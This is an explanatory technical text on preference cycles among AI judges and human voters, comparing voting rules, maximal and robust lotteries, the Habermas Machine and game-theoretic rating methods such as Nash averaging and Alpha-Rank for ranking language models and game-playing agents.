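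Several methods, including PGED, delete verdicts until no cycle remains. Liu, Zhang and colleagues propose such a method for training. The judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt, and the method ranks the responses, mainly by wins minus losses. It then deletes every verdict that contradicts the ranking, and each response's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining verdicts.

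The argument for deleting verdicts assumes that the responses have a true ranking and that the judge makes independent mistakes. Suppose there are six responses and the judge wrongly prefers the worst to the best. Each of the four responses in between then completes a cycle, because it loses to the best and beats the worst, unless the judge is also wrong about one of those pairs. A correct verdict can be in a cycle only if another verdict in that cycle is wrong, so wrong verdicts tend to be in more cycles. In simulations with 8 to 12 responses, 85% of the deleted verdicts were errors, compared with about 20% of all verdicts.

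Those simulations cannot show that real cycles are errors, because they are built on that assumption. The argument also fails for a single cycle of three, in which every response has one win and one loss. Unless the verdicts differ in strength, there is no basis for choosing which one to delete.

The training results are also inconclusive. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B five times with each method and tested it on Arena-Hard, where another AI judge, GPT-4.1, compared the answers. Deletion scored 52.9 and ordinary win rates scored 51.6, but the standard deviation between runs was about one point, so the difference could be chance. The least-squares method described earlier, which keeps every verdict, scored 52.5. Deleting random verdicts from cycles scored 51.6, the same as leaving the cycles in place.

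If a cycle reflects a real trade-off, deleting a preference to break it loses information. Suppose that three responses rank ABC on accuracy, BCA on brevity and CAB on tone, and that the judge prefers the response that is better on more criteria. Deleting "C over A" leaves A in first place, even though C is better than A on two of the three criteria. The developer would no longer see that the best response depends on how much each criterion matters. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove valid preferences in such cases.

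Before deleting any verdicts, a developer could have the AI judge compare the same pairs again in both orders, which would remove much of the noise and position bias. If cycles remain, separate verdicts on each criterion could show whether there is a trade-off between criteria.

A judge that scores each answer separately cannot form a cycle, and it can also be harder to mislead. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote losing answers in a more assertive, complex or flattering style without changing their content. This changed about 35% of pairwise verdicts, compared with 9% when the judge scored each answer separately. But separate scores may not distinguish between answers of similar quality, where cycles are most common.

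### What a judge's cycles say about people

A judge's cycle rate is poor evidence of how often people's preferences form cycles. Groups can form cycles because their members disagree, and an AI judge may not reproduce that disagreement. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* used moral dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should save. In the human choices, it found one ordering that protected children and pregnant women (59% of the weight) and another that protected doctors and executives (26%). Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, which resembled the first human one (a correlation of 0.68). The model was more consistent than the group of people partly because its ordering left out the minority's view.

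A judge's verdicts can form cycles even when people's preferences don't. These cycles can come from position bias or from false beliefs, such as those about Denver, which don't reflect what users want. In RewardBench 2, one response is better than the others by design, so any cycle that includes it must contain at least one wrong verdict.

The cycles are more useful as a warning about a particular ranking. Pokharel and colleagues suggest having the judge compare every pair in a small sample, such as 30 items, before ranking the full set. Many cycles in the sample would mean that the full ranking depends heavily on how the ranking method resolves them.

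Cycles in an AI judge's verdicts might also identify pairs on which people are closely divided. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed cycles most often when it compared similar models, and the few cycles in Arena's votes were also among models with similar results. To find out whether the same answers cause both, researchers would need to have people and an AI judge compare the same sets. The images that the professional designers ranked would be a good place to start.

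## Rules for choosing when no option beats all others

If every option loses to at least one other, a majority would have preferred something else to whichever one a developer picks. Voting theorists have proposed many rules for this case. Some use only the winner of each comparison, while others also use the margin of victory. The most thoroughly studied rule for AI evaluation assigns each option a probability instead of selecting a single winner.

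### Using only who beats whom

A tournament solution picks a set of best options from the record of which option beats which. Suppose that four models have this record:

| Model | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | D |
| B | C, D | A |
| C | D | A, B |
| D | A | B, C |

The top cycle, or Smith set, is the smallest set of options whose members all beat every option outside it. An option belongs to the set if a chain of wins leads from it to every other option. Here A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so the top cycle contains all four models.

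The top cycle can include an option even when every voter prefers the same alternative to it. This happens when three voters rank four models ABCD, BCDA and DABC. All three prefer B to C, but C is in the top cycle because it beats D, which beats A, which beats B.

The uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. B covers C because it beats both C and D, the only model C beats. No other model is covered, so the uncovered set is A, B and D. *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (2020) notes that these are the options that can reach every other option through a chain of at most two wins. For example, D beats A, which beats B and C, but C needs three wins to reach B. If everyone prefers one option to another and there are no ties, the preferred option always covers the other. For example, if everyone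 prefers B to C, anyone who ranks C above D also ranks B above D, so B beats D whenever C does.

Copeland's rule picks the options with the most wins, so A and B tie with two each. The rule takes its name from a 1951 proposal, but according to *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* (2008), Ramon Llull suggested an equivalent idea as early as 1283. Adding a near-copy of an option can change the result. If we add a near-copy of D, B beats it and A loses to it, so B wins alone.

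None of these rules can choose within a cycle of three, which, as explained earlier, requires the margins.

### Using the margins

In the running example, A beats B by a margin of 0.2, B beats C by 0.1 and C beats A by 0.4. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule all pick C.

Minimax picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. A's worst defeat is 0.4, B's is 0.2 and C's is 0.1.

Ranked pairs goes through the results from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. It accepts C over A, then A over B, and rejects B over C. This gives the ranking C, A, B.

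Schulze's rule compares chains of wins, in which each option beats the next. A chain's strength is its smallest margin, and one option ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. C beats A by 0.4 and A beats B by 0.2, so the chain from C to B through A has a strength of 0.2. The only chain from B to C is the direct win, with a strength of 0.1, so C ranks above B. The same method ranks C above A and A above B.

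In a cycle of three, all these rules have the same effect as ignoring the pairwise result with the smallest margin. As shown earlier, fitted scores also put C first, but they put B above A.

With more options, the rules can pick different winners. Suppose that a fourth model, D, loses to each of the others by 0.04. Minimax picks D because its worst defeat is the smallest of the four, even though D loses every comparison. Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule still pick C. Clones can cause this problem. For example, A, B and C might be versions of one system. If its developer had released only one version, minimax would have picked that version over D.

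*The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) describes ranked pairs as the closest rule to Schulze's in the criteria it meets, but the two can still pick different winners. Suppose that 21 people compare models W, X, Y and Z, with these results:

| Winner | Loser | Lead in votes | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | X | 17 | Accepts |
| Y | X | 9 | Accepts |
| W | Y | 7 | Accepts |
| X | W | 5 | Rejects |
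| Y | Z | 3 | Accepts |
| Z | W | 1 | Rejects |

Ranked pairs puts W first, while Schulze's rule puts Z first, and neither answer is obviously wrong. Schulze's rule ranks Z above W because the chain from Z to X to W has a strength of 5, and the chain from W to Y to Z has a strength of only 3.

### Choosing by lottery

A maximal lottery is a mixture of options that no other option or mixture beats on average. It is an optimal strategy in a game where two players each name a model without knowing the other's choice. The first player's payoff is the margin by which their model beats the opponent's, and the second player's payoff is the negative of that.

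| First player names | Opponent names A | Opponent names B | Opponent names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |

An opponent can exploit any predictable choice. Against a player who always names C, for example, the opponent can name B and gain 0.1 each time. Suppose instead that the first player names A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. To avoid losing on average, whatever the opponent names, the player needs

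- 0.4c ≥ 0.2b, in case the opponent names A
- 0.2a ≥ 0.1c, in case the opponent names B
- 0.1b ≥ 0.4a, in case the opponent names C.

These conditions simplify to 2c ≥ b, 2a ≥ c and b ≥ 4a. Together they imply b ≥ 4a ≥ 2c ≥ b, so all three must hold with equality. Since the probabilities add up to one, A gets 1/7, B gets 4/7 and C gets 2/7.

Each option's probability is proportional to the margin of the contest it is not in, which is 0.1 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. The same is true of any cycle of three. If the opponent names A, the player gains by naming C and loses by naming B, and these must balance:

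c × (margin of C over A) = b × (margin of A over B).

The ratio of b to c is therefore the ratio of C's margin over A to A's margin over B. The other two conditions fix the other ratios in the same way. B gets the highest probability because it is the only model that beats C, and it does so narrowly. If the opponent names C, B's probability must be four times A's for the narrow wins from naming B to offset the heavy losses from naming A.

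A model drawn from this lottery wins half of its comparisons with each of the three models. Always choosing C would give a lowest win rate of 45%, against B, and always choosing A or B would give a lower one. Drawing each model a third of the time would also fall short of 50%, because that mixture wins only 45% of its comparisons with C.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every table of margins has a maximal lottery. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, the lottery is unique whenever the number of voters is odd, and linear programming can find it efficiently. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability.

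### What each rule guarantees

Three guarantees are especially relevant to comparing AI models. A rule is Condorcet consistent if it picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. It is clone invariant if adding clones of one option does not affect the other options' chances. It is population consistent if, whenever two separate groups of voters would get the same result, the combined group gets that result too.

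Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule are not population consistent. Suppose group 1 has the win rates of the running example and group 2, equally large, has a cycle in the opposite direction.

| Comparison | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| B against C | 55% | 47% | 51% |
| C against A | 70% | 49% | 59.5% |

In each group, C has the narrowest defeat, so minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule all pick C. But when the groups vote together, B beats both A and C, so all three rules pick B. An evaluator who reported results for each half of the users and for all users together would recommend C for each half but B overall.

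The next table combines a comparison by Lanctot and colleagues with results from *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* and the minimax example above. When every voter ranks all the options, Borda's rule orders them by average win rate. Random dictatorship picks one voter at random and chooses that voter's favourite.

| Rule | Condorcet consistent | Clone invariant | Population consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
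| Borda | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | No | No |
| Minimax | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Schulze | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random dictatorship | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Clone invariance in this sense covers only exact clones, which every voter ranks next to each other. Versions of a model rarely meet that condition. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) points out that even for exact clones, ranked pairs needs a refinement of its original definition to satisfy clone invariance.

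The maximal lottery's population consistency follows from its definition. If a lottery does not lose on average to any opponent in either of two groups, it does not lose in the combined group, because its average margin there is a weighted average of its margins in the two groups. The example above does not violate population consistency, which applies only when the same lottery is maximal in both groups. In that example, C's probability is 29% in group 1's lottery and 83% in group 2's.

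In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig prove the much stronger result that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency, a stronger form of clone invariance. Composition consistency requires that, when several versions replace one option, the other options keep their probabilities and the versions split the original's probability in the proportions the rule would give them if they were the only options. Suppose B's developer releases a second version and 52% of people prefer the first. The maximal lottery still gives A 1/7 and C 2/7, and it gives the remaining 4/7 to the first version of B.

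The theorem also gives a reason to use the margins unchanged. Cubing every margin before solving the game would raise B's probability in the running example from 57% to 88%. This variant still handles clones correctly and always picks a Condorcet winner when one exists, but it is not population consistent.

The proof assumes, among other technical conditions, that if a rule accepts two lotteries as equally good, it must also accept any mixture of them. The original paper left open whether the theorem holds without this assumption, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) shows that it does not.

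Both conditions are reasonable for a leaderboard, since developers can easily release many versions of a model and evaluators often combine votes from different groups. But Condorcet-consistent rules can pick different winners only when there is no Condorcet winner, and each of the Arena datasets described earlier had a model that no other beat.

### The bipartisan set as a shortlist

A developer who does not want to randomise can use the lottery to draw up a shortlist. The bipartisan set contains every option that has a positive probability in at least one maximal lottery. In the running example, it contains all three models. In the four-model example, if all wins count equally, A, B and D each get a probability of 1/3 and C gets zero. The original definition treats all wins as equal, while Khalaf and colleagues use the actual margins.

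Removing a model that is not on the shortlist does not change the shortlist. A tournament solution is called stable if adding or removing such models does not change its choices, and *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (2020) proves that no stable solution is more selective than the bipartisan set. The shortlist is also usually short. In simulations cited in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, maximal lotteries gave positive probability to fewer than four options on average, even with 30 to choose from.

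Lanctot and colleagues extend the method to produce a full ranking. They find a maximal lottery, put the models with nonzero probability in the top tier, remove them and repeat with the rest. They applied this to AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, treating each task as a voter that ranks 25 models by their results. GPT-4 beat every other model, and the next five tiers also had one model each. The seventh lottery gave chatglm a probability of 0.56 and text-bison-001 a probability of 0.43. Unlike a list of scores, the tiers show where the order is unclear, but with only eight voters, a change in one or two tasks could rearrange the tiers.

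### Objections to randomising

Many people would object to a process that sometimes picks the less popular option by chance. In the running example, the lottery picks A one time in seven, although 70% of people prefer C to A.

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) defends randomising with Condorcet's example, in which each of three options is the first choice of a third of voters. Any fixed choice would favour one of three equally large groups, while the maximal lottery gives each option a probability of 1/3. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* adds that the lottery randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner, and that the probabilities can instead be shares of time or money. A company could send four sevenths of its requests to model B.

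These replies are most convincing for decisions that people make often. A chatbot answers the same kinds of question many times, so the chances average out. A hospital choosing one model to train its staff on decides only once, so they cannot. In the running example, picking C would reduce the lowest win rate from 50% to 45%, which may be a small loss in return for a predictable choice.

### Small changes in who votes

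Maximal lotteries can also change abruptly when the mix of voters changes. In the invented example from Khalaf and colleagues, English and Spanish speakers disagree only about whether model 1 is better than model 3. Model 1 gets all the probability if English speakers cast 51% of the votes, but if they cast 49%, the pooled votes form a cycle and models 1 and 3 get 49.5% each.

This jump has little effect on the pooled win rate. If the evaluator kept recommending model 1 after the shift, model 1 would still win 49.4% of its comparisons with model 3. In general, the old lottery's average margin against any opponent falls by no more than the largest change in any single margin. Rules that pick one winner can also jump. In the running example, if A's margin over B fell from 0.11 to 0.09, minimax would switch from C to B, while C's probability in the lottery would fall only from 18% to 15%.

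The effect on each group can be much larger. When English speakers are in the majority, the lottery recommends model 1, which wins only 20% of its comparisons with model 3 among Spanish speakers. The robust lotteries proposed by Khalaf and colleagues protect against such results. A robust lottery has the best result under the least favourable opponent and mix of groups, where the mix may differ from the observed one by at most a share ρ of the voters. It is an ordinary maximal lottery when ρ = 0. With ρ = 1, all voters may come from a single group, so each lottery is judged by its result in the group it serves worst.

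In the invented example, the robust lottery with ρ = 1 gives model 1 a probability of 2/3 and model 2 a probability of 1/3.

| Recommendation | Lowest win rate, English speakers | Lowest win rate, Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Robust lottery | 40% | 40% |

The lottery includes model 2 instead of model 3 because both groups prefer model 2 to model 3, even though Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1.

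Khalaf and colleagues tested robust lotteries on 37,109 Arena votes about 23 models, 71% on English prompts and the rest on Polish, Russian and Chinese prompts. Raising ρ produced the trade-off described earlier between the worst-served and best-served language groups, and it also made the results more predictable. The ordinary lottery's overall win rate was about six percentage points lower on held-out votes than on the votes used to choose it, compared with about two points lower at ρ = 1. The same trade-off appeared in HUMAINE, a dataset that records voters' ethnic groups.

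The evidence about particular pairs of models is much weaker. The comparison with the most disagreement between languages, Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude Opus 4, had 54 votes in English but only 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese.

Robust lotteries can also cost more to run. The mixture for ρ = 1 included Claude Opus 4, which at the time cost $15 per million input tokens, 12 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model in the ordinary lottery. An evaluator can cap the average price, and Khalaf and colleagues found that the robust lottery gave the worst-served group a substantially higher win rate than the ordinary one across a range of budgets. Adding clones or even inferior copies of a model still doesn't affect robust lotteries, but they are not population consistent.

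The choice of ρ is partly a value judgement. Khalaf and colleagues show that, to allow for sampling error in the groups' shares of the vote, it is enough to set

ρ = √(K/n) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n),

where K is the number of groups, n is the number of votes and δ is the accepted chance of error. For four languages, 37,109 votes and a 5% chance of error, this is only about 0.024. A much larger ρ needs another justification, such as an expected change in who uses the models or a belief that small groups deserve equal protection. The method also protects only groups that the evaluator can identify, which on Arena means language groups.

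### The Habermas Machine and minority vetoes

All Condorcet-consistent rules let a narrow majority overrule a large minority. If 51% of people slightly prefer answer A and 49% find it offensive and strongly prefer B, each of these rules picks A. Even a maximal lottery gives B no chance, while random dictatorship picks B 49% of the time.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses Schulze's rule to choose group statements on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), each member of a group writes an opinion, and a language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and Schulze's rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* explains that the system repeats this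 process to produce four statements, which the members rank themselves, and Schulze's rule picks one based on their rankings. Members can then criticise that statement, and the system drafts revised versions for another vote.

The study behind the system, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), involved 5,734 participants. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated vote contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the statements. The first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minority opinions more than proportional weight.

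*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* argues that such averages are not enough, because Schulze's rule does not guarantee a minority any influence in a particular group. Suppose the language model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. Everyone regards the neutral ones as interchangeable, but a slight majority prefers the insult. The insulting statement is then a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other statement, so Schulze's rule picks it. Any other Condorcet-consistent rule, such as ranked pairs or maximal lotteries, would also pick it, so switching to one of them would not answer the criticism.

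The proportional veto core, the proposed alternative, gives every coalition of voters a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition with 30% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. In the example, the 49% minority can block the insult because it prefers 99% of the statements to it and needs only to prefer more than 51%. Unlike robust lotteries, the core protects every coalition without requiring anyone to identify the groups in advance.

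To test the idea, the researchers used GPT-5 mini to simulate 100 people with varied backgrounds and to write 100 statements on each of six political topics. Each rule was given only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The researchers measured the selected statement's distance from the veto core of the full set as the share of voters one would have to disregard in each coalition so that no coalition could block the statement.

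| Rule | Abortion | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule designed for the core | 0.08% | 0.00% |
| Borda | 0.75% | 0.14% |
| Schulze | 1.08% | 0.33% |
| Most first choices | 8.65% | 1.42% |
| Random statement | 6.09% | 1.08% |

Schulze's rule did worse than the veto rule on all six topics, but its average shortfall was never much more than 1%, and the test measures exactly what the veto rule was designed to achieve. The results suggest that severe failures like the insult are uncommon, at least among simulated people and statements, but they are weak evidence about real groups.

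The veto core also ignores strength of preference, since it uses only rankings. Tessler and colleagues note that an earlier version of the Habermas Machine tried to weigh how strongly people felt. That approach assumes that strength of feeling can be compared between people, and it rewards participants who exaggerate. Halpern and colleagues defend voting rules differently, pointing out that maximal lotteries are optimal by a precise measure of how much welfare a rule loses. But no rule based only on who prefers what can avoid such losses entirely, because the same votes can come from mild or intense preferences.

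Protecting minorities in this way also conflicts with clone invariance. The number of neutral statements makes no difference under Schulze's rule, but under the veto core it counts as evidence that the insult is a fringe view. This would be risky on a leaderboard, because a developer could release many versions of a model to help a coalition block rival models. The organisers of a discussion control which statements the language model drafts, so they have less reason to worry about clones. However, the minority's veto then depends on the model. If most of its drafts were insulting, the minority could no longer block them.

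## Lessons from rating game-playing agents that beat each other in circles

Researchers who train programs to play games ran into cycles years before chatbot leaderboards existed. Strategies in a game often counter one another, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program can learn to beat its latest version and forget how to beat an older one. Bertrand and colleagues mention cycles in the video games StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, against a league of earlier versions to avoid such cycles.

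Games are also convenient for studying cycles because programs can replay a match until the noise is negligible. After 10,000 games between two programs, the 95% confidence interval extends about one percentage point either side of the measured win rate. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example from the board game Go, with two stripped-down versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. One AlphaGo version relies on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other on a policy network, which suggests moves.

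| Winner | Loser | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) | AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo (policy) | Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen | AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% |

Elo predicts the wrong winner for two of the three pairs. Balduzzi and colleagues corrected all three predictions by giving each program two extra numbers, much as the disc model does. But better match predictions do not determine which program a developer should call the best. Researchers have proposed several methods for deciding that.

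| Method | Input | Output | Can a copy of one agent change the others' ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash averaging | Win rates for every pair, or scores on every task | A rating for each agent | No |
| Alpha-Rank | Payoffs for every combination of agents | The share of time that each agent prevails | Yes |
| Voting-as-Evaluation | A ranking of the agents on each task | A winner or a full ranking | Depends on the voting rule |
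| Deviation ratings | Payoffs for any number of players | A rating for each agent and task | No |

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging in 2018. It uses the same kind of game as a maximal lottery, but the payoff is the average log-odds of winning instead of the margin. The calculation has three steps:

1. Convert the win rates into log-odds.
2. Find the mixture that no other mixture beats on average. If there are several, take the most even one.
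3. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against that mixture.

In the running example, the mixture is 14% A, 58% B and 28% C. Each model's average log-odds against it is zero, so all three tie. Suppose a fourth model, D, wins 40% of its comparisons with A, 20% with B and 30% with C. Its rating is −1.10, and nearly three quarters of that comes from its result against B, which makes up most of the mixture.

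Adding copies of an agent does not change the ratings from Nash averaging. In the earlier example, three agents form a lopsided cycle, and adding a copy of C makes B look far better than A on average. Nash averaging splits C's third of the mixture between the two copies and still rates every agent at zero.

The method can also rate agents by their scores on tasks. One player then picks a mixture of agents, and the other picks the mixture of tasks on which those agents score worst. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 agents, including a human, on 54 Atari video games, after rescaling each game's scores to run from 0 to 1. The human tied with the best programs for first place. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that programs had seemed better than humans because the collection contains too many games that suit programs.

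The tie is weaker evidence than it seems. Every agent in an equilibrium mixture has the same rating, so the human only needed to do well on the few games that the second player picked. Lanctot and colleagues repeated the analysis with eight programs on 54 Atari games and found a four-way tie for first place that depended on only four of the games. When they added a human and a program that moves at random, the human joined another four-way tie, which also depended on four games, only one of them the same as before.

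### Alpha-Rank

Finding a Nash equilibrium can be intractable when a game has more than two players or when one player's gain is not the other's loss. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) instead rates agents by simulating evolution in a population of, say, 50 members who all start with the same agent. Occasionally one member switches to a different agent, and members then copy one another, favouring whichever agent does better. The new agent either takes over the population or dies out before another appears. An agent's score is the long-run share of time that every member uses it.

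If the newcomer's payoff is higher than the resident's by d, its chance of taking over is

(1 − exp(−αd)) / (1 − exp(−mαd)),

where m is the size of the population and α is how strongly members favour the better agent. If the payoffs are equal, the chance is 1/m. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing.

In the running example, we can use win rates as payoffs, so d is the margin. With α = 10 and m = 50, A takes over from B in 86% of attempts, B from C in 63% and C from A in 98%. Takeovers in the other direction almost never happen. C fills the population 42% of the time, B 31% and A 27%. C lasts longest because A almost never displaces it and B often fails to.

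As α rises, however, the better agent becomes certain to take over, and the shares approach one third each, whatever the margins. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal prizes, for example, the Nash equilibrium gives rock 1/16, paper 5/8 and scissors 5/16, but Alpha-Rank gives each 1/3. Omidshafiei and colleagues consider equal shares appropriate because they want to describe which agents survive, rather than advise a player what to choose.

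Copies do affect Alpha-Rank, as Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deviation Ratings*. If a copy of B joins the running example and α is high, two agents can displace C, where before only one could. C's share falls from 33% to 20% and A's rises to 40%, while B and its copy get 20% each. Alpha-Rank is therefore a poor fit for leaderboards where developers can submit many versions of a model.

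The largest test used 56 snapshots, saved during chess training, of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns by playing itself. The final snapshot scored 0.39, and the runner-up, from 94% of the way through training, scored 0.22. A snapshot from 86% of the way through ranked fifth, above several later ones, so more training did not always help. In a simulated two-a-side football game, Omidshafiei and colleagues found many cycles among ten agents, and six of the agents kept a share of the population in the long run.

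### Tasks as voters

Nash averaging needs scores that are comparable across tasks. If it used the raw Atari scores, every agent's rating would depend on a single game, skiing, because its scores are large negative numbers. Lanctot and colleagues avoid this problem with Voting-as-Evaluation, which treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents by their results. The evaluator then chooses a voting rule to combine the rankings. This requires no rescaling, but it discards the size of each difference, so a narrow lead on a task counts as much as a large one.

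The choice of rule can decide the winner. Lanctot and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary pentathlon whose five events rank three athletes ABC, ACB, CAB, CAB and BCA. C finishes ahead of each rival in three of the five events, so C is the Condorcet winner. But A and C each win two events, so they tie on first places. Each also finishes ahead of a rival six times in total, so they tie under Borda's rule and Elo.

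The choice of voting rule hardly mattered on the Atari data. Lanctot and colleagues tried nine rules on the eight programs, and all nine ranked Rainbow first. Only A3C changed its position relative to the others. The rules agreed this closely even though no two of the 54 games ranked the programs in the same order. Nash averaging had put Rainbow and A3C in its four-way tie.

Lanctot and colleagues also tested whether voting rules can predict results, using 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven people negotiate and betray one another. They counted each game as a vote, ranked the players using about 90% of the games, and counted how many pairs of players finished in the opposite order in the rest. Over 50 random splits of the data, Copeland's rule made the fewest errors, significantly fewer than Elo, and Borda's rule made significantly more than Elo. The 52,958 players averaged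 only about four games each, so the differences may be due more to how each method handles sparse data than to how it handles cycles.

### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues treat a chatbot comparison as a three-player game in which two players each choose a model and the third chooses a prompt. Such games can have many Nash equilibria with no obvious way to choose between them, so the researchers use a looser concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium. A coordinator draws a combination of choices, one for each player, from a distribution that everyone knows. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player would gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed choice instead.

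The deviation rating of a choice is the average gain from committing to it, which is zero or negative in equilibrium. The method picks the distribution that minimizes the largest such gain. It fixes the ratings of the choices that reach this minimum, then repeats for the others. Each step is a linear program, and the ratings are always unique.

Marris and colleagues illustrate the method with another version of rock-paper-scissors. Rock takes 4 points from scissors, paper takes 2 from rock and scissors takes 1 from paper, but two players who make the same choice each lose 8. The coordinator can avoid these clashes by drawing rock and paper 55% of the time, paper and scissors 28%, and rock and scissors 17%, and deciding at random who plays which. Each player then breaks even on average. A player who always plays rock instead will sometimes clash with the other player, and loses an average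 of 2.82 points per round. Always playing paper or scissors loses the same amount, so all three choices are rated −2.82. Averaging each choice's payoffs equally over the opponent's three possible choices would instead put rock first with −2, followed by paper with −2.33 and scissors with −3.67.

Adding a copy of an agent does not change the ratings, because committing to the copy yields the same gain as committing to the original. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, deviation ratings differ from Nash averages only by a constant.

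The third player also changes which tasks count as important. In Nash averaging, the opponent looks for tasks the agents do badly on, and these can include tasks that nobody can do. Marris and colleagues instead reward the third player for finding tasks that separate the two agents. On Atari data for 20 agents, three recent programs tied for first under this method, and the human ranked seventh, up from 18th by average score.

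### Where cycles occur in games

Cycles may be less of a problem among the strongest agents. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the strategies in most games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top, with height representing skill and width the number of cycles. Cycles are most common at middle skill levels. The shape narrows at the upper end because results between the best players depend more on skill than on style, and at the lower end because few strategies lose to nearly everything.

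Czarnecki and colleagues prove that very long cycles exist in many games. If each player can send n bits of information through its moves before either side is certain to avoid losing, then for any pattern of wins and losses among about 2ⁿ strategies, the game contains strategies that produce it. Each strategy identifies itself through its opening moves, and the two sides then follow a prearranged table of who should lose on purpose. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern among 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

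Strategies that lose on purpose are weak, so this proof does not show that cycles become rarer near the top. The evidence that they do comes from nine real games, whose strategies Czarnecki and colleagues sorted into layers using equilibrium mixtures, much like the tiers in the previous section. The size of each layer indicates how cyclic the game is at that level of skill. They found the spinning-top shape in all nine games.

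Votes on language models only partly resemble this pattern. In the Arena datasets discussed earlier, one model was unbeaten and the known cycles were further down. But in the 2023 votes, the cycles were among the nine lowest-ranked of 20 models, where a spinning top should be narrowing again, and changing two votes would have removed them all.

There is also less reason to expect cycles to become rarer among the best chatbots than among the best game players. Chess and Go have a perfect way to play that no opponent can beat, so cycles must eventually run out as players improve. People don't agree on what a perfect chatbot answer would be. Once all the leading models answer accurately, the remaining differences may be matters of taste, and cycles could become more common.

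### Using these ratings for language models

The clearest benefit so far is protection against repeated prompts. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* rates 17 models on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, using a game between two models and a prompt. On the original prompts, the equilibrium ratings gave nearly the same order as Elo, with a few models shifting one or two places. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. With 250 extra prompts, Gemini fell well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ratings even with 500.

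A biased judge can still skew ratings that are protected against copies. The judge in this experiment was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the researchers warn that it may favour its own answers. The equilibrium ratings also depended heavily on a small set of prompts that separated the strongest models.

The same researchers simulated how a rating might influence developers. In each round, they added the new model that would get the highest rating. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in the skills that were most common in the prompts, while under equilibrium ratings they improved at a wider range of skills. The effect would probably be weaker in practice, because real developers have goals besides leaderboard rank.

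Equilibrium ratings often produce ties, which can be informative or misleading. Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to August 2024 data from LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place. The tie reflects real differences in strengths. Claude was good at generating code, for example, and Gemini at summarising. A user who knows which task matters can choose between them.

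The tie that Lanctot and colleagues found on AgentBench is harder to defend. GPT-4 was the best of 25 models on seven of the eight tasks, but Nash averaging rated it equal to GPT-3.5 Turbo. This happened because the equilibrium put 86.5% of the weight on online shopping, the one task GPT-4 did not win, and gave no weight to six of the others. Voting-as-Evaluation ranked GPT-4 first under every rule.

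A single odd model can also create a tie. Suppose a flagship model beats a mid-range model 70% of the time, the mid-range model beats a niche model 90% of the time, and the niche model beats the flagship 51% of the time. These results form a cycle, so Nash averaging rates all three models at zero. If the niche model's win rate against the flagship falls to 49%, the flagship beats both other models, and the mid-range model's rating drops to −0.85. Alpha-Rank, with a high α, would go from giving each model a third of the total score to giving the flagship all of it.

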